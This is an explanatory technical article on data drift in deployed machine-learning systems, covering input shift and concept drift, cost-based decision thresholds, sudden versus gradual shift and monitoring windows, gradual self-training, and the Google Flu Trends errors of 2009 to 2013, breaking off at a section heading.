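# Data drift in deployed machine-learning systems: sudden and gradual input shift and its effect on decision risk

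## What input shift is and how a prediction becomes an action

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples, each of which pairs an input (the words of a search, a product description, a patient's record) with the correct output. The model then predicts outputs for inputs it receives later. Developers normally assume that new inputs will resemble the past ones, but often they don't. Shoppers type different words, shops change what they stock, and hospitals admit patients with a new disease. Input shift, also called data drift, is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs that a deployed model receives. It matters because people and software act on predictions, for instance by refusing a payment or reordering stock. Decision risk is the expected loss from those actions. How much a shift raises this risk depends on what changed, how fast it changed,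 and how much confidence is required before acting.

### Two parts of a joint distribution

Write x for the input and y for the correct output. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every pair, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Input shift is a change in P(x), how often each input occurs. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), "the probability of y given x", which is how often each output is correct for a given input. With concept drift, the same input now has a different correct answer.

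An invented example from a marketplace's search box shows both. On an October day, the marketplace handles 10,000 searches, and 100 of them are for "mask". Ninety of those shoppers want a Halloween costume and ten want a face covering. Then a pandemic begins, and the number who want a face covering rises to 1,000 while all other searches stay the same. P(x) has changed because "mask" has risen from 1% of searches to about 10%. P(y | x) has also changed because the share of "mask" searches that a costume would satisfy has fallen from 90% to about 8%. A ranking model that lists costumes first is now wrong for more than 90% of "mask" searches, up from 10%. If "mask" searches had grown just as much but 90% of those shoppers had still wanted a costume, this would have been input shift alone, and the ranking would have served them as well as before.

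In this example, people who want coverings type "mask" just as they did in October, but there are more of them. This is called label shift, where P(y), the overall frequency of each correct output, changes while P(x | y), the distribution of inputs that go with each output, stays the same. The same joint distribution can be written as P(y) × P(x | y) or as P(x) × P(y | x), so a change in P(y) alone can change both P(x) and P(y | x) and appear as input shift and concept drift together.

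Something close to this happened at Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. On the morning of 2 April 2020, after reports that the US government would recommend masks in public, searches for "face masks" rose 100-fold within hours (Wahba, 2020, *How selling $133 million worth of face masks in April helps Etsy*). Etsy's chief executive searched for the phrase and got a lot of Halloween masks. The ranking had been reasonable until then, because people who searched the site for "masks" had generally wanted costumes (Modern Retail, 2020). By 8:30 a.m. staff were sorting the top 5,000 results by hand. The press accounts do not give the number of failed searches, so the case is better evidence that the meaning of the search changed than of how much harm the change did.

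The research literature uses these terms more loosely. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, calling a change in P(x) alone "virtual drift" and a change in P(y | x) "actual drift". *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) also starts from the joint distribution, and illustrates the different kinds of change with a reader who follows property news while looking for a flat. If the news site gets a new editor with a different style, the inputs shift. If a crisis produces more articles about homes and fewer about holiday houses, the labels shift. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, concept drift occurs because articles that used to be relevant no longer are.

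Whether a shift counts as a change in P(x) or in P(y | x) depends partly on which variables x includes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland, so people with identical inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states, which is a change in P(y | x). When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, so much of the apparent change in P(y | x) came from the missing input. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) states more generally that changes in P(y | x) are prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables,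 whereas changes in P(x) dominate in images, which people label consistently.

### When a change in P(x) alone does harm

Lu and colleagues correctly observe that virtual drift leaves the decision boundary unchanged. A pure input shift can still lower a model's average performance, because that average weights each input by P(x). If inputs on which the model was always weak become common, the average gets worse even though the prediction for each input is as good or bad as before.

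Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write this as a sum. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average loss on input x in the old period and Z₁(x) its average loss on the same input in the new one. Let E₀ and E₁ stand for averages over the old and new mix of inputs. Then

change in average loss = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The bracket measures the effect of changing the mix of inputs while the relation between x and y stays the same. The last term measures the effect of changing that relation under the new mix. If a model errs on 5% of ordinary inputs and 30% of unusual ones, its error rate is 7.5% when unusual inputs make up a tenth of the total and 17.5% when they make up half. The bracket accounts for the whole increase. The error rate can also fall if easy inputs become more common.

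Cai and colleagues measured the effect by varying the ages of the people in the training data. Young people are easier to classify, since most of those up to 25 are still in school. A model trained on data that overrepresented them was 69% accurate on the general population, and giving more weight to the older people in that data raised accuracy to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, accuracy was 66%. There were no older people to reweight, so the researchers added samples from all ages, which raised accuracy to 73%. These tests compare populations rather than periods, but the same arithmetic applies when the mix changes over time. They also suggest treating inputs that were rare in past data differently from those that were absent, because only the rare ones can be reweighted.

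Average accuracy can hide a large drop within a small group. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts hospital readmission with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. That difference may not matter clinically, but if it comes entirely from a group that makes up 5% of patients in both hospitals, accuracy within that group is 40 points lower in the second hospital.

### Sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring change

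A shift is sudden if it is complete before anyone can update the system, so whether it counts as sudden depends partly on the system. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines drift as abrupt if the time between the end of one stable distribution and the start of the next is no longer than a limit δ. The paper leaves δ open because the right value depends on the application.

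Whether a shift is sudden depends on how long the system takes to update. In early April 2020, Etsy had no product category for face coverings, so sellers listed them under costume masks and other headings. Demand surged in one morning, but releasing a new category took about two weeks, partly because of translation and because machine-learning models and search indexes had to run with the new version (Etsy, 2022). Etsy has since cut the process to hours, so the same surge would now be a much smaller problem for the category system, even though demand would rise just as fast.

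A gradual shift spreads over many update periods, and each step is small. It often consists of old and new sources running side by side in changing shares. The property reader of Gama and colleagues may drift from homes to holiday houses while still going back to the old topic for a time. Webb and colleagues express such a mixture as

P_t = (1 − f) × P_old + f × P_new

where f rises from 0 to 1. When f is 0.3, three cases in ten come from the new source, and the old model still suits the other seven. Incremental change works differently, by continuous movement through intermediate states. Gama and colleagues give the example of a sensor that slowly wears out: no reading comes from the "old" instrument any more, and each is slightly further off than the last.

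Researchers define "gradual" drift differently. Gama and colleagues and Lu and colleagues use the term only for a mixture of the old and new distributions. Webb and colleagues call that mixture "probabilistic drift" and use "gradual" for any transition in which the distribution moves no more than a set distance in a set time. The wider meaning is probably more useful to someone running a system, who needs to know whether routine updates can keep pace.

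Recurring change brings back an earlier distribution, as when Halloween shopping returns every October. Lu and colleagues point out that the task is then to find the best-matching old pattern quickly instead of learning from scratch. For example, a shop that discarded its costume ranking in April would need it again by autumn.

Deployed systems meet all these speeds of change, and much of it reaches them by four routes:

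- Search terms change with events. *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (2026) compared categories of web search during COVID-19 with the period before it. Health gained most worldwide, and cooking, household work, technology and finance gained too.
- Catalogues change when a shop adds products or reorganises old ones. Etsy moved over 220,000 listings into its new category, which altered an input to its search and machine-learning systems while the masks themselves stayed the same.
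- Language use changes as words gain new senses and writers adopt new styles.
- Tool outputs change when a supplier alters its software. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling other programs, receives whatever those programs return as its input. An older equivalent, from Gama and colleagues, is a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one whose calibration differs.

### From a probability to an action

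For a yes-or-no question a model usually outputs a probability p, and somebody has to decide what to do with it. Let F be the cost of a needless action and M the cost of a missed one, each measured against the right action in the same circumstances. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding back is a mistake with probability p and has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is at least as good when

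(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M, which rearranges to p ≥ F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. With F = 1 and M = 4, it is 1/5, or 0.2. At p = 0.3, the average loss is 0.7 from acting and 1.2 from holding back. At p = 0.1, the losses are 0.9 and 0.4, so holding back is better. At p = 0.2, both choices have an average loss of 0.8.

A bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, as Elkan (2001) shows in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In his example, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, catching a fraud is worth $20, an approved honest payment earns 2% of its value, and an approved fraud loses the full amount. For a $1,000 purchase, F is $40 (the $20 annoyance plus $20 of lost earnings) and M is $1,020 (the $1,000 loss plus the $20 for catching the fraud), so the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud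 reaches about 4%. For a $10 purchase, the threshold is about 40%. Standard software does not adjust the threshold to these costs by default. The popular library scikit-learn acts at 0.5, which is correct only if the two mistakes cost the same. Its guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is most likely not optimal.

The same ratio of costs also determines the best choice of quantity. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) uses the example of a shop that must order stock before it knows demand. If each unsold item costs 1 and each missing item costs 4, the shop should order enough to cover demand on 80% of days. The relevant days are those the order will serve, because the paper defines risk as expected loss under the distribution in force when the decision takes effect. That distribution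 may differ from the one in the historical records. When demand has risen, an order based on those records leaves the shelf empty too often.

The threshold F / (F + M) depends only on F and M, so if they stay the same, input shift does not change it and instead does harm through errors in p. The rule therefore depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the cases to which a calibrated model gives 0.2, about one in five turns out positive. A model can rank cases correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common, simple classifier, tends to do this because it outputs probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If such a model gives 0.05 to cases whose true frequency is 0.25, a rule with a threshold of 0.2 wrongly takes no action on any of them. For naive Bayes, he recommends finding by experiment the score that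 corresponds to the true threshold. Calibration errors affect the decision only when they put p on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a model that outputs 0.6 where the true probability is 0.9 still triggers the right action. When an error does change the action, the excess loss (the average loss from the chosen action minus that from the best one) grows with the distance between the true probability and the threshold.

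Input shift can spoil calibration without any concept drift. Suppose a model predicts 0.2 for every case in two equally large groups, and the true frequencies are 0.1 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The model is wrong about both groups, but the errors cancel in the overall average, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If the riskier group grows to nine-tenths of the total, the overall frequency rises to 0.28 while the model still predicts 0.2, even though the frequency within each group stays the same.

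Label shift is easier to repair if someone can estimate the new base rate (the overall share of positive cases). Elkan proved a formula for the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, p / (1 − p). The corrected odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. If the base rate rises from 10% to 20%, that ratio is 2.25, and a case that the model scores at 0.10 should now score 0.20. At a threshold of 0.2, every case with an old score between 0.10 and 0.20 now warrants action, but an uncorrected system would miss them all. The formula assumes that P(x | y) has not changed. If positive cases have also begun to look different, the corrected probabilities will be wrong too.

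## One decision rule under a sudden and a gradual shift

If nobody corrects a system after the base rate doubles, it misses every case with an old score between 0.10 and 0.20, but some of those misses add much more expected loss than others. A case with an old score of 0.10 now has a true probability exactly at the threshold, where acting and holding back have the same expected loss. A case with an old score of 0.19 has a true probability of about 0.35, so holding back has a clearly higher expected loss than acting. Excess loss is the difference between the two, and its daily values can be added up to compare a sudden shift with a gradual one.

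### The cost of landing on the wrong side

Let q be the true probability of a positive case and p the model's prediction. As before, F is the cost of a needless action, M the cost of a missed one, and t = F / (F + M) the threshold. Holding back costs qM on average and acting costs (1 − q)F, so the difference is

qM − (1 − q)F = (F + M)q − F = (F + M)(q − t)

If q is above t, acting is cheaper by this amount. If q is below t, the difference is negative and holding back is cheaper by the same formula with the sign reversed. The system doesn't know q, so it compares p with t instead. Therefore

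excess loss = 0 if p and q fall on the same side of t, and (F + M) × |q − t| otherwise.

If F = 1 and M = 4, then t = 0.2. In a case with q = 0.3 and p = 0.15, the system wrongly holds back, and the excess loss is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A prediction of 0.01 would have given the same excess loss, and a prediction of 0.21 would have given none. Small errors are more likely to matter when the decision is about quantity. In Cheng and colleagues' stock-ordering example, nearly any error in the order adds some expected cost.

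Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove a version of this formula that a team can estimate from data. They replace q, which can't be observed for a single case, with the observed frequency of positives among cases that received the same score. They also show that a team can repair miscalibration by moving the threshold instead of correcting the scores, provided higher scores still go with higher frequencies. If a shift leaves every score at half the true probability, acting at a score of 0.1 gives the same decisions as doubling the scores and acting at 0.2. Either repair requires recent cases with known outcomes. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) finds that the cost-based threshold is safe when calibration is perfect, but used without either repair on miscalibrated scores, it can be very harmful, depending on the costs.

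### Errors that average out still cost money

Noise in a model's predictions can increase expected loss even when the predictions are right on average. Suppose the true probability is 0.3, the decision threshold is 0.2, and predictions are normally distributed around a mean of 0.3. If the standard deviation is 0.05, about 2.3% of predictions fall below the threshold. Each of these adds 0.5 to the expected loss, so the average excess loss is about 0.011 per case. If a shift towards unfamiliar inputs doubles the standard deviation to 0.10 without changing the mean, about 16% of predictions fall below the threshold and the average excess loss rises to about 0.079 per case, about seven times as much.

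Noise adds the most expected loss at a moderate distance from the threshold, because mistakes very close to it are frequent but add little loss, and mistakes far from it add more loss but are rare. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the expected excess loss above the threshold peaks at about 0.043, where the true probability is about 0.24. A shift that moves many cases into that region therefore raises decision risk even if the model predicts no worse than before.

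Perfect calibration doesn't prevent this kind of loss. The earlier model predicts 0.2 for two equally large groups whose true frequencies are 0.1 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, the decision rule is to act on every case. This is right for the riskier group but adds a loss of 0.5 per case in the other, or 0.25 per case across both groups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this part of the loss "grouping regret", because it comes from giving the same score to cases with different probabilities. No correction that uses only the score can remove it.

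The variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score doesn't determine the size of this loss. The variance in the example is 0.01, but with the same variance the loss would be as little as 0.05 per case if most cases had a true probability of exactly 0.2 and a few had 0 or 1. To estimate the loss, a team has to look at differences within the group, for example by comparing outcomes for different kinds of customer who received the same score.

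### A jump and a slow rise

Suppose a shift eventually produces 100 units of excess loss a day, or 0.5 units on each of 200 daily cases. In a sudden shift, the daily excess loss jumps from 0 to 100 overnight. In a gradual one, it rises by half a unit a day and reaches 100 on day 200. An alarm goes off when the daily excess loss reaches a set level, and the repair takes nine days from then. These numbers are illustrative. Excess loss depends on true probabilities, so nobody can observe it directly, and a real alarm would have to use a substitute measure.

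The jump causes a total loss of 9 × 100 = 900. The rise causes a loss of d²/4 by day d, the area of a triangle with base d and height d/2, so its total depends heavily on when the alarm goes off.

| Shift | Alarm level per day | Day of alarm | Day of repair | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to 100 | 20 or 60 | 0 | 9 | 900 |
| Rise to 100 | 20 | 40 | 49 | about 600 |
| Rise to 100 | 60 | 120 | 129 | about 4,160 |
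| Rise to 100 | never reached | none | none | 10,000 by day 200 |

The gradual rise causes less loss than the sudden jump only if the alarm level is below about 25 units. The jump passes both a lower and a higher alarm level at once, so a team that tests its alarm only on jumps can't tell from those tests which level to choose.

If the loss rises by s units a day, the alarm level is a and the repair takes R days, the total is

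a² / (2s) + aR + sR² / 2

The first term is the loss that accumulates before the alarm. It grows as s shrinks, because a slower shift stays below the alarm level longer. If the same rise took 400 days instead of 200, the total at an alarm level of 20 would increase from 600 to about 990.

The comparison changes if the alarm needs correct outcomes and these arrive 14 days after the predictions (the label delay). The sudden shift then runs for 23 days and causes a loss of 2,300 units, while the gradual shift, with an alarm level of 20, causes a loss of about 990. Each day of delay adds 100 units under the sudden shift but less under the gradual shift, which is still at an early stage.

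Lowering the alarm level also lets ordinary fluctuations set off the alarm. One standard remedy, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), is to add up small deviations over time and raise the alarm when the sum is large. Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, tested a detector of this kind on a simulated radio link. A model predicts an upper limit for the interference in the next moment, and the transmitter reserves capacity accordingly. A limit that is too low risks losing the message, while one that is too high wastes capacity, so the two errors have different consequences, as M and F do.

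The detector detected an abrupt step in interference within a few hundred samples but took about ten times as long to detect a gradual ramp. The delay depended on how sharply the shift changed the frequency of each interference level, rather than on how large the shift was. In two scenarios where only the traffic load changed, the detector missed the shift in 22% and 26% of runs. Those misses probably did little harm, since adapting the model in the load-only scenarios changed the capacity used by at most 0.4%.

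Failing to adapt was much more harmful elsewhere. The limit was supposed to hold 99% of the time. With a model trained once on 1,000 samples, it held 96.5% of the time before any shift and between 59% and 75% of the time in the main drift scenarios. The model kept producing plausible limits throughout. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong result without an error message.

### Fixed and moving reference windows

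The result in the last row of the table can occur even when the alarm works, if the monitor makes an unsuitable comparison. A monitor compares current data with a reference window, which is past data treated as normal. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, distinguish fixed windows, which keep the same data until somebody resets them, from growing windows, which add new data to the old, and sliding windows, which keep their length and move forward.

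Suppose the alarm goes off when the daily loss is 20 units above its level in the reference window. With a fixed window from before the shift, it goes off on day 40. If the monitor instead compares each week with the previous one, the difference never exceeds 3.5 units and the alarm does not go off. Comparing with four weeks earlier gives a difference of at most 14 units, still too small. The reference has to be at least 40 days back to detect this rise.

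A moving window shows a sudden shift only temporarily. With weekly comparisons, the new level becomes the reference within about two weeks, and the difference disappears even if nobody has repaired the system.

Monitoring companies describe the same problem in their product manuals. Splunk's *Monitor KPI data drift in ITSI* gives the example of disk usage that rises slowly for weeks while the alarm thresholds readjust every day, until a fault occurs that may destroy data. The manual offers a separate drift check for such cases. Fiddler's *baseline type* recommends fixed baselines for measuring absolute drift and rolling baselines (for example, set four weeks back) for catching sudden changes.

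A test with a fixed reference window, by contrast, keeps reporting changes that are harmless or already dealt with, such as the end of a shopping season, until someone chooses a new reference. But it can require less computation. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes a drift test for large data streams that uses a moving reference on research data from the Harvard Dataverse and a fixed one on data from the online retailer Trendyol. The fixed reference substantially reduced the computation needed and ensured that any change in the test result came from the current data.

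Small windows suit sudden drift but may miss gradual change, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains, and large ones may miss rapid drift. Averaging explains part of this. Suppose the monitor averages the loss over the past 40 days to smooth out noise and keeps its alarm level at 20. After the jump, the average takes eight days to reach 20, which raises the total cost from 900 to 1,700. During the gradual rise, the average reaches 20 on day 60 instead of day 40, raising the cost from about 600 to about 1,190.

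Hinder and colleagues warn that a badly chosen split between old and new data can hide a drift completely, because the test uses only averages over each window, though they cite theoretical work suggesting that this is rarely a problem in practice. Keeping several reference windows of different sizes avoids relying on a single split. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) traces this approach to earlier work by Lazarescu and others. In the example, a short window compared with last week would catch the jump, and a fixed window would catch the rise.

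### When movement in the inputs changes the loss

The straight rise was an assumption. Whether a real shift produces one depends on the model, because inputs can move a long way without changing its predictions. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, derives a limit on how much the expected loss of a frozen model, one that nobody updates, can vary while its inputs move:

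Var_U(r(U)) ≤ (β²T / π²) × ∫₀ᵀ E‖J_f(X_t) Ẋ_t‖² dt

The symbols have these meanings:

- r(t) is the expected loss at time t, and T is the length of the deployment.
- U is a moment chosen at random between 0 and T, so the left side is the variance of the expected loss over the deployment.
- X_t is the list of input values at time t, and Ẋ_t is their velocity, the speed and direction in which they are moving.
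- f is the model's score. Its Jacobian J_f(X_t) lists how much the score changes per unit of change in each input, so J_f(X_t)Ẋ_t is how fast the movement changes the score.
- ‖·‖² is the squared length of that result, E averages it over inputs, and the integral adds it up over the deployment.
- β limits how fast the loss can change relative to the score as the inputs move.

In the proof, Landers first uses a standard inequality to show that the variance of r is at most T/π² times the integral of its squared rate of change. For the straight rise over 200 days, the variance is about 833, close to the limit of about 1,013. Landers then replaces the rate of change of the loss with β times the rate of change of the score.

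Movement therefore matters only in directions where the model is steep. Suppose the score is 3a + 0.1b, where a and b are inputs. If a moves at one unit a day and b stays still, the squared rate of change of the score is 9. If b moves at that speed and a stays still, the squared rate is 0.01, and the bound is 900 times smaller. A monitor that measured only how far the inputs moved would give the same reading for both shifts.

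The bound limits how much the loss varies over time but not how high it is. For example, a model that is wrong equally often every day has no variance in its daily error rate, even if that rate is high.

The theorem does not cover jumps, because it assumes that every input follows a continuous path with a finite average squared speed. It allows a very steep climb, but the limit it gives is then too high to be useful. If the loss climbed from 0 to 100 in a single day of the 200, the first step of the proof would limit the variance to about 203,000, although the variance of a quantity that stays between 0 and 100 cannot exceed 2,500. The theorem fits slowly ageing sensors better than search terms or product codes, which change in discrete steps.

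Even a smooth input shift can change the loss without changing the score. Suppose P(y | x) stays the same over time but the inputs move to a region where positive cases are more common. A model that gives the same score in both regions will be wrong more often. Landers adds a remainder term to the bound for this effect. The term covers differences in P(y | x) between inputs, but not changes over time (concept drift).

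A simulation shows why the remainder is needed. Landers trained models to be flat in the direction of the coming shift. When the probability of a positive was the same for all inputs, this training cut the variance of the loss from 0.0092 to 0.00000006. When the probability rose steeply along the path, the variance was 0.0055, though the models were still nearly flat. In all 400 runs where the probability varied between inputs, the bound failed without the remainder and held with it.

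### Four directions of drift in a gas sensor

The main test on real data used 16 metal-oxide gas sensors, whose readings changed over three years. The data came in ten consecutive batches, with 128 input values per measurement, and the task was to tell five gases apart. Landers trained on batches 1 and 2, chose settings on batches 3 to 5, and then froze the model for the 8,523 measurements in batches 6 to 10.

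To predict how the sensors would drift, he compared the averages of the first five batches after removing the effects of gas type and concentration. This gave four directions of drift in the 128-dimensional data. He then tried three training penalties on steepness, applied in those four directions, in all directions, or strongly in the four and weakly in the rest. The results below are averaged over ten training runs. "Loss" means cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability.

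| Training method | Average loss | Variance of loss between batches | Loss in last batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.15 | 0.65 | 3.01 | 58% |
| Flat in four random directions | 2.12 | 0.62 | 2.96 | 57% |
| Flat in the four drift directions | 1.24 | 0.34 | 1.95 | 68% |
| Equally flat in all directions | 1.27 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 50% |
| Mixed, chosen for low loss | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.49 | 66% |
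| Mixed, chosen for stability | 0.97 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 60% |

A model that gave each gas a probability of one-fifth would have a loss of about 1.61. The model with ordinary training had a higher loss even though it identified the right gas 58% of the time, so many of its errors must have been confident. Confident errors matter for any decision that depends on a probability threshold.

Random directions brought almost no improvement, which is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered. Flattening everything gave the steadiest loss but the lowest accuracy. The mixed methods had the lowest average loss, but their performance was uneven across gases. The version chosen for low loss identified acetaldehyde only 7% of the time, compared with 37% for the version chosen for stability.

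The method requires past drift to indicate the direction of future drift. Here Landers also had samples labelled with known concentrations, which many deployed systems lack. His results on other data were less clear. On air-quality readings from an Italian city, directions estimated in advance reduced the average error in seven of ten runs but the variance in only four. On electricity demand in Tetouan, Morocco, random directions worked about as well as estimated ones.

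### Following a gradual shift without labels

A gradual shift has an advantage over a sudden one because an old model may still be right about most of the new inputs at each step, so a team can use its answers to train the next model. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, call this gradual self-training. The first model learns from labelled data. It then labels the next batch of unlabelled inputs, a new model learns from those labels, and the process repeats with each later batch.

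"Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation" tests gradual self-training on classifying photographs of American high-school seniors by gender. A model trained on pictures from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other pictures from those years and 75% accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later pictures raised accuracy on them to 77%, and self-training through the years in between raised it to 84%. On handwritten digits that rotated gradually by up to 60 degrees, gradual self-training raised accuracy from 32% to 88%. Self-training on all the unlabelled digits together, ignoring their order, reached only 38%, so most of the gain came from following the sequence.

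The method's guarantee depends on several assumptions. Every example must move less in one step than the margin, the distance that the model keeps between its decision boundary and the examples. Some simple model must separate the classes well at every step, but it can be a different model each time, so P(y | x) may change too. Class proportions must stay constant, which rules out label shift. Training must include regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model simple and preserves the margin. Without regularisation, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on the photographs and from 88% to 46% on the digits.

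Even then, the guarantee is weak. The upper bound on the loss grows by a factor of 2 / (1 − ρR) at each step, where ρR is the size of the step as a fraction of the margin. If each step is half the margin, the factor is 4, and a starting loss of 0.001 gives a bound above 1, the largest possible loss, after five steps. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss itself grows exponentially. They also show that self-training can double the loss even when the data hasn't shifted, so it isn't safe to leave running as a precaution.

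Later work gives a more favourable picture. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove under weaker assumptions that the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps:

final error ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε₀ is the starting error, T the number of steps, Δ the average distance between consecutive batches and n the number of examples in each batch. The symbols O and Õ leave out constant factors, and Õ also leaves out logarithms. More steps bring in more data, which shrinks the last term, but they also accumulate labelling errors, which increases T/√n, so there should be a best number of steps. Wang and colleagues found that the error first fell and then rose as they added steps on four datasets: two of altered digits, the school photographs and one of forest cover. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) still uses the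 same procedure of training on the model's own labels.

Gradual self-training fails when old and new sources run side by side and only their shares change gradually. Kumar and colleagues tested this by replacing upright digits with digits rotated by about 55 degrees, a twentieth at a time. Each batch differed little from the last, but each replaced digit changed abruptly. Gradual self-training was 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.0% for adapting directly to the final batch. The method would also fail on searches for "mask", because the query is the same whichever product the shopper wants. A model that had learned to label it "costume" would keep doing so and train the next model to do the same.

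## Search terms: Google Flu Trends from 2009 to 2013

Google Flu Trends, a public website that Google ran from 2008 to 2015, used the volume of searches such as "flu symptoms" to estimate how many people were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Such a search looks the same whether the person is ill or has just read a news story about flu. The estimates were too low in spring 2009, barely rising when a new flu virus reached the United States, and too high in almost every week from August 2011 to September 2013. Official counts followed within a week or two, so researchers could measure both errors closely.

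### How the system turned searches into an estimate

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness (fever with a cough or sore throat). The figures take one to two weeks to appear. Google wanted the same figures within about a day. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how Google engineers and the CDC built the first model.

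The Google Flu Trends team started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week, so that growth in Google's overall traffic would not be mistaken for an epidemic. Then they fitted 450 million models to test how well each query separately could reproduce the CDC's figures in nine regions. They added the best queries one at a time and got the closest match to held-out weeks with 45 of them. Some lower-ranked queries, such as those about high-school basketball, merely share a season with flu, and the match dropped steeply after the team added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

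The final model has one input, Q, which is the fraction of all searches that these 45 queries make up. Its output is P, the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), and using it keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. The constants β₀ and β₁ are fitted to past data, and ε is the error. When P and Q are small, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so if β₁ were 1, doubling the flu-related searches would roughly double the estimate. On 42 weeks of data that the engineers had kept aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

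The model adds the queries together before fitting, so it can't reduce the weight of a single query that has stopped tracking flu. It also was not fitted to any summer outbreaks, because the engineers left out the weeks outside the winter season, for which the CDC supplied no figures. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that they could not be certain how people would search in a pandemic, and that worry among healthy people might inflate the estimates.

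### Spring 2009

The H1N1 virus, or "swine flu", had the opposite effect at first. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared the CDC's figures with those from the original model and from the updated model that replaced it on 24 September 2009. The table below gives the correlation and the root mean square error (RMSE), in percentage points of doctor visits. RMSE measures the typical size of the errors, with extra weight on large ones.

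| Period | Original model: correlation | Original model: RMSE | Updated model: correlation | Updated model: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic, 2003 to March 2009 | 0.906 | 0.6 | 0.942 | 0.5 |
| First wave, March to August 2009 | 0.290 | 0.8 | 0.945 | 0.1 |
| Second wave, August to December 2009 | 0.916 | 2.3 | 0.985 | 0.7 |
| Whole pandemic period | 0.912 | 1.8 | 0.989 | 0.5 |

The original model's correlation fell sharply in the first wave, but its errors were largest in the second, when many more people were ill. Over the whole pandemic period, the RMSE was three times its earlier level, and the estimates averaged 1.4 points too low.

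The main reason was a change in what people searched for. Queries about complications of flu, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people typed them less often than expected from the number of doctor visits. Cook and colleagues built separate models from single queries and found that the one for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures, while those for "symptoms of pneumonia" and "symptoms of bronchitis" fell well short. Searches for names of the disease rose early on, but they made up only about 1% of the volume, too little to offset the drop. For a model whose only input was the total, this was also concept drift, because the same Q now corresponded to more patients.

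The reasons people searched differently are less clear. The virus caused a different pattern of complications, and it arrived in spring, when people with flu may use different words to describe it. There is also some evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks, which would have raised the official figure without any change in searching.

Google rebuilt the model by the same method, but added data from 29 March to 13 September 2009 to the training period and allowed less common queries into the pool. The new model used about 160 queries, only 11 of which had been in the old one.

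| Topic of query | Share of search volume, original model | Share of search volume, updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Flu complications | 42% | 6% |
| Related diseases, such as strep throat | 16% | under 1% |
| Cold and flu remedies | 12% | 4% |
| Antibiotics | 12% | 0% |
| Specific symptoms, such as fever | 6% | 39% |
| Symptoms of a complication | 6% | 11% |
| General flu symptoms | 2% | 30% |
| Names for flu | under 1% | 3% |

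The mix of searches also kept changing in the updated model. Searches for specific symptoms fell from 39% of its volume before the pandemic to 20% in the second wave, and searches for general symptoms rose from 30% to 38%, yet the total still tracked doctor visits. The model's excellent result for the first wave is weak evidence of its accuracy because Google had trained it on those weeks. The model made its first live estimates about five months after the outbreak began.

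Cook and colleagues also excluded the weeks of 27 April and 3 May 2009 from the pandemic calculations because of the intense media attention. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) analysed national figures in which the spring wave peaked in the week ending 2 May. The evaluation by Cook and colleagues therefore omits the weeks when health officials most needed a reliable number.

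### Correlation and the size of the error

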